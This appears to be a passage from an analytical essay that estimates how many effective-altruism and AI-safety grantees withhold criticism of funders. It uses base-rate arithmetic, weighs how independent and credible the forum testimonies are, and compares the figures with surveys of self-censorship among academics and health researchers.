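Suppose a field has 2,000 grantees, and six of them post that they have withheld criticism of a funder. If *h* is the share of grantees who hold back and *q* is the share of those people who post about it, the expected number of posts is 2,000 × *h* × *q*. Many combinations give the same answer:

| Share who hold back | Number who hold back | Share of them who post | Posts |
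|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 60 | 10% | 6 |
| 15% | 300 | 2% | 6 |
| 30% | 600 | 1% | 6 |
| 60% | 1,200 | 0.5% | 6 |

The six posts determine only the product of *h* and *q*, which is 0.003. They are consistent with self-censorship being rare and the people who experience it being fairly willing to say so, but also with it being common and those people being unwilling to say so.

A few unreliable posts make this worse. Suppose 3% of 2,000 grantees hold back and 5% of those post about it, which gives three genuine reports. If 0.15% of the other 1,940 also post, because they exaggerate or have a different grievance, they add about three more. About half of the reports would then come from people who had never withheld anything, even though hardly anyone in the field was being dishonest.

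Changes over time are also hard to interpret, because the number of posts can rise without more grantees holding back. If 30% of grantees hold back throughout and the share of them who post about it doubles from 1% to 2%, the number of posts rises from six to 12. After FTX collapsed, more people may have been willing to describe a fear they had felt for years. Chance also matters with numbers this small, since anywhere from two to 11 posts would be unremarkable when six are expected.

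A survey could help measure *q* by asking people who had held back whether they had ever said so publicly. If one in 50 had, the estimate from six posts would be about 300 people, or 15% of the field. But with only 50 respondents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 11%, so the number of people holding back could be under 60 or include the entire field. A survey large enough to measure *q* well would also measure *h* directly, so nobody would need to count the posts.

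### How many separate sources there are

Several of the reports draw on each other. For example, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* uses the pressure on Cremer and Kemp as evidence that deep critics face censorship from their superiors, so treating it as a separate case would count the same events twice.

The anonymous group added one detail missing from Cremer's announcement, namely that the dispute caused significant conflict within Kemp's institute, CSER, for much of 2021. A member of the group may have seen this conflict, which would make the detail partial corroboration. But the group gave no source, and its members might also have heard about the conflict from Kemp or one of his friends.

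The posts from February 2023 are even more closely connected. Quinn wrote *The number of burner accounts is too damn high* in response to other people's anonymous posts, and the grantee was replying to Quinn. *Criticism Thread* cites three earlier posts as the reason it was started, including one about shallow and deep critiques. Later that month, Gooen mentioned several recent posts that complained about EA's leaders, and took the anonymity of many of them as a sign of discomfort. His report of his own nervousness is independent of those posts, but his broader claim partly relies on them.

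Habryka's testimony can also be mistaken for that of several people. Citing both Moskovitz's concession under Berger's 2024 announcement and the 2025 interview *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* means relying on Habryka twice, although Moskovitz does add his own account of his decisions.

A commenter under the grantee's post pointed out that if several burner accounts report the same thing, the number of people who saw it could be anything from one to the number of accounts. Someone replied with the case of a troll who had used multiple accounts to attack AI safety, claimed to have attended events they hadn't been to, and made up experts who agreed with them. The EA Forum treats using several accounts to make an opinion look widespread as a serious violation of its norms, but readers usually can't tell whether someone has done this. The grantee said they had no other active burner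 accounts.

Roughly two to 13 people gave first-hand reports of fearing funders. The detailed reports come from the group of about ten, the grantee and Gooen. An anonymous user under Cremer's 2021 post also feared losing any chance of a job or grant. The total is about 13 if everyone in the group shared the fear and no one is counted twice. But the grantee and the anonymous user could both belong to the group, and readers can't confirm that the group had ten members. In the most extreme case, one person wrote all the anonymous reports and Gooen is the only other source.

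The testimony probably comes from several people, since the group's members said they had reached most of their criticisms independently before they talked to each other. But that statement is about their criticisms of EA, not their fears, and people who read the same forum will often notice the same problems.

The second-hand reports from Cremer and Kemp, Plant, RobertM, Habryka, Rowe and Open Philanthropy draw on different conversations. If we count the group as one source and leave out the anonymous user's short comment, there are about nine reasonably separate sources. They cover researchers in Oxford and Cambridge, staff in Berkeley and people who work on animal welfare, so one person can't have invented them all. But they may describe some of the same people. For example, a nervous researcher who confided in both Plant and Cremer would appear in both accounts.

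### What the speakers could know

People are usually well placed to report their own fear, even if they are wrong about the grant. But they can misremember their motives, and they may cite fear over being busy because it makes a better story. The grantee was describing decisions from two years earlier. Their old post from a burner account might have shown how they felt at the time, but they chose not to identify it. A draft or a message to a friend from that time would be better evidence than a recollection, but nobody in the table published one.

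Someone with a burner account risks little by lying, but the grantee also had little to gain. Motives matter more when an anonymous author accuses other people. One commenter considered it "false, harmful, and self-defeating" to believe that critics need anonymity because their targets never forgive, and thought the belief was popular because it let people feel brave while spreading vague smears. That is a good reason to check accusations against funders carefully, but a weaker reason to doubt someone who only admits to having been afraid.

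People who defended the funders also made mistakes. One commenter thought the grantee was unfamiliar with how EA worked and was "grasping at straws" out of anxiety, but then described Constellation, an office that Open Philanthropy's staff shared with several grantees, as a WeWork that was too full to take more applicants. Others explained that this was a different office, and one of them recalled that Constellation didn't really have an application process, which matched what the grantee had said. Being right about this doesn't establish that the grantee worked in EA, because an earlier forum post had already described the arrangement. But an error about an office or a grant is a poor reason to dismiss everything else that someone on either side says.

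Named insiders who describe other people's fear can accurately report what they heard without knowing whether it was true. Their credibility depends partly on whether the story helps them. RobertM and Cremer passed on fears they themselves doubted, which counts in their favor. Plant had had trouble with funding himself, which gave him better access to unhappy people but may have made him more receptive to their complaints.

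Habryka had more at stake than most. One commenter suggested that he was frustrated with almost everyone who funded or did anything unconnected to his own organization. He responded with a long list of work he was grateful for, including that of Google DeepMind's safety team and the writing of Holden Karnofsky, whose leadership of Open Philanthropy he disagreed with. The list makes it less likely that he was just hostile to everybody, but it doesn't confirm his claim that other groups received hints about their funding.

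Funders have an incentive to play down grantees' fear, so Open Philanthropy's remark about it is some evidence that the fear is real. A funder's assurance that it doesn't punish critics is less informative, because a funder that did punish them would probably say the same.

The commenter who defended Open Philanthropy shortly before starting work there knew more about the movement's leaders than most critics did. They had also seen people miss interesting opportunities by worrying too much about criticism. But they admitted to being more trusting than average and said that things might happen in private that would appall them.

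That commenter also pointed to an attempt by Torres, a prominent critic of the movement, to find evidence of censorship. Torres claimed to have spent months collecting reports from people all over EA. According to the commenter, the part of the resulting article about people being "canceled" described only one actual incident, in which an unknown moderator deleted a Facebook post in 2013. The commenter said that whoever deleted it now considered the deletion a mistake.

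If the commenter described the article fairly, the article is modest evidence against widespread, well-documented punishment, since Torres had good reason to publish the strongest cases available. It is much weaker evidence against self-censorship, because someone too afraid to criticize a funder may also be too afraid to confide in Torres, one of the movement's best-known opponents.

### How common self-censorship is elsewhere

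Many people outside EA censor themselves too. In *Silence in the Classroom* (2024), the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech advocacy group, surveyed 6,269 faculty members at 55 American colleges and universities. Of these, 35% said they had recently toned down something they wrote because they feared controversy, compared with 9% of social scientists in a McCarthy-era survey.

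The 35% isn't directly comparable with the share of grantees who hold back criticism of funders. Faculty members may have worried about students, colleagues or strangers on the internet, and toning down an article is less drastic than not writing it. An advocacy group that campaigns on this subject may also attract responses from people especially concerned about it.

Cory Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, surveyed 470 professors about controversial claims in their field. Tenured professors reported as much self-censorship and fear of the consequences as untenured ones, which suggests that a grantee with a secure income might still keep quiet for social reasons. But the survey dealt with subjects such as group differences, where a professor can lose friends and standing as well as a job. A complaint about a funder's strategy may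 be much less sensitive once the funder no longer pays the critic.

Clark and colleagues also found that professors who were more confident in the taboo claims censored themselves more, so public discussion will make these claims look less popular among experts than they are. Plant suspected that funders underestimate disagreement for a similar reason.

Health researchers have provided more direct evidence about funders. In *He who pays the piper calls the tune* (2021), McCrabb and colleagues asked researchers who had published trials on subjects such as nutrition, smoking and sexual health whether a funder had tried to suppress their findings. Half replied (104 people), and 18% of them reported at least one of seven kinds of interference. The most common, reported by 9%, was a funder's reluctance to see results published because it considered them unfavorable.

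This study measured what funders did rather than what researchers withheld, so it is more relevant to whether fear of funders is justified than to how common that fear is. Even on the first question, the comparison is loose, because a health agency that paid for a trial may want to suppress a disappointing result about its own program, whereas an AI safety funder usually has less at stake in a single paper. The survey also sampled researchers whose trials had been published, so it could have missed cases in which a funder stopped publication. And because half of those researchers didn't reply, the share of the whole group who had experienced interference could be anywhere from 9% to 59%.

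Nonprofits are the closest comparison in one respect, because they also depend on foundations that can decline to renew a grant. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a research organization, runs confidential surveys for foundations in which grantees rate, from 1 to 7, how comfortable they feel approaching the foundation if a problem arises. Grantees should be more candid with an outside organization than with the funder. But a grantee could be comfortable reporting that a project is behind schedule and still be unwilling to say that the foundation's strategy is wrong, so a high score can't show how many grantees have withheld criticism.

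These surveys make it more plausible that some grantees in EA and AI safety hold back, because it would be surprising if they were all more outspoken than tenured professors. But even if many grantees hold back, that alone would not show that funders are to blame. If grantees toned down their writing as often as the faculty members did, 700 out of 2,000 would do so, and six public reports would come from fewer than 1% of those 700. That could happen even if funders were no more intimidating than a university.
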